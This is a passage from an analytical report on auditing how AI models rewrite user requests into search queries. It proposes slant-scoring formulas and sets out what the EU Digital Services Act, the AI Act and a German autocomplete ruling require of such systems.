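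For each run, they would log every query in order, every page retrieved, the pages cited and the answer. Logging only the wording of the queries isn't enough, because ChatGPT's searches can also carry limits on websites and probably on the age of pages. Mohanadasan found another setting that seems to control how much text comes back from each result. An assistant that receives only a short excerpt may miss caveats elsewhere on the page.

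People who don't know which request produced a query would then score it from −1 (presumes harm) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (presumes benefit). They would score the requests in the same way. Let R₊ and R₋ be the average scores of the favourable and unfavourable requests, and Q₊ and Q₋ the average scores of the queries that followed. Two figures then summarise what the rewriter did:

Carry-over = (Q₊ − Q₋) / (R₊ − R₋)

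Shared slant = (Q₊ + Q₋) / 2 − (R₊ + R₋) / 2

Suppose two users' requests score +0.3 and −0.3, and their rewritten queries score +0.2 and −0.7. The carry-over is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the rewriter has widened the gap between the users by half. A value of 1 would mean it had passed their slants along unchanged, and 0 that it had removed the difference. The shared slant is −0.25, so the rewriter also pushed both users towards the harms. Carry-over would tend to drive people with different beliefs apart, while a shared slant would move everyone the same way.

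Auditors should average the direction of all the queries in a run, since a search for risks followed by one for benefits is balanced. They should also score the retrieved pages for direction and reliability. As a baseline, they could put the person's own words into an ordinary search engine. If "is caffeine bad for me?" returns mostly warnings there too, the rewriter isn't the main cause.

If scores typically vary by 0.7 points from run to run, a test needs just over 190 runs of each wording to detect a 0.2-point difference between two wordings four times out of five. That would be enough for one question about caffeine, but a claim about a whole product would need dozens of questions on different subjects.

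How far such a test can get depends on the product:

| Product | What auditors can obtain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Exact queries, on screen and in administrators' logs | Access for anyone outside the organisation |
| ChatGPT | Queries from the developer interface, donated conversations and browser data | Memory in the developer interface, and a documented format for the browser data |
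| Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | Queries in donated conversations | A random sample of users |
| Google's AI Overviews | Cited pages | The fan-out queries |
| Web of Science and Scopus AI | The keyword search | The text used for vector search |

Auditors can run the basic paired test through ChatGPT's developer interface, but they can't use it to find out whether memory gives different users different queries. To test that, they would need ordinary accounts with planted memories and would have to read browser data whose format OpenAI changed in August 2026. On AI Overviews, they can test which sources come back but can only guess how the query wording contributed.

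This kind of audit measures the queries but not the reasons for them. A query that repeats a user's wrong guess may be an attempt to check that guess, as in Xiao and Yu's experiment. Where the developer interface allows it, auditors could replace the slanted query with a neutral one and see whether the answer changes.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that had contained only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the stricter rules, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in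 *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect to apply from January 2027.

The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT fits this definition even when it answers from its training, because it meets the same need as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the definition covers the chat function. Query rewriting is more clearly covered, since it happens only when ChatGPT runs a search. It is less clear whether the definition covers ChatGPT's memory, although memory can supply words for a query.

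Articles 34 and 35 require very large services to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design, including risks to public health, elections and media pluralism. A rewriter that regularly slanted searches about medicines or candidates would seem to fall within these duties. OpenAI might then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by telling the model to look for contrary evidence. But a risk assessment deals with patterns across society and doesn't oblige a company to show a user what it searched for.

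Companies also have considerable freedom in how they assess themselves. *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) explains that Google devised its own method because regulators had given no guidance. Google wrote 42 statements of possible harm, estimated how severe and how likely each would be without safeguards, and then judged how much risk remained with them. It lists AI that interprets the intent behind queries as a safeguard, because this can steer people towards helplines and away from harmful material. The same AI could also slant a search, so a regulator would want to see how often it gets the intent wrong.

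The Act also regulates recommender systems, which select or rank information for users. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. It doesn't cover ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine, and a general explanation of ranking also wouldn't reveal an individual query. Article 38 covers very large search engines and requires them to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. If a court treated a query built from saved memories as part of a recommender system, users would have a right to a version without those memories, though ChatGPT's users can already turn saved memories off.

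### AI Mode and access for researchers

Google Search is designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission's July 2026 list has no separate entry for AI Mode or Gemini. The Commission has still treated AI features in search as part of its supervision. Google submitted a special risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in Europe, and the Commission was reviewing it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Google’s AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025).

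In April 2026 the Italian communications regulator asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode under the Act. Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) reports that the request followed a complaint from newspaper publishers, who fear losing readers. The complaint does not address how Google words its queries.

Data access may be the most useful part of the Act for this subject. Article 40 allows researchers who pass a vetting process to request internal data to study systemic risks, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, is already using this route to investigate AI Overviews. A wider group of researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on a service, but that doesn't include hidden queries. Progress may be slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications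 by the end of 2025, and that researchers had withdrawn six of them.

OpenAI will also have to publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT, including who paid and when they ran. Researchers could use those dates to test whether a company's name starts to appear in queries after it begins advertising. Even if they found such a pattern, a penalty could take years. The Commission fined the shopping service Temu in May 2026, two years after designating it.

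### The AI Act and the German autocomplete ruling

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems more generally, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This ban, in Article 5, applies only if the techniques cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so an accidental slant in a search about caffeine would almost certainly fall outside it. The article also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A lender's assistant that secretly added "instant approval" to the searches of people in debt would come much closer to being banned.

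Article 50's transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark certain AI-generated content. A company could meet both requirements without showing users any of its assistant's queries.

German law offers a stronger remedy for one kind of harm. In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by a businessman and his company that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and the German word for "fraud". The court held that such suggestions can violate a person's rights, since users will assume the connection is real. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it knew of a violation.

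The ruling protects people named in suggestions but not the people searching. It also depends on someone seeing the suggestion and complaining. If an assistant silently added "fraud" to a search for the same businessman, he would have no suggestion to complain about, even though the pages it found could harm him just as much.
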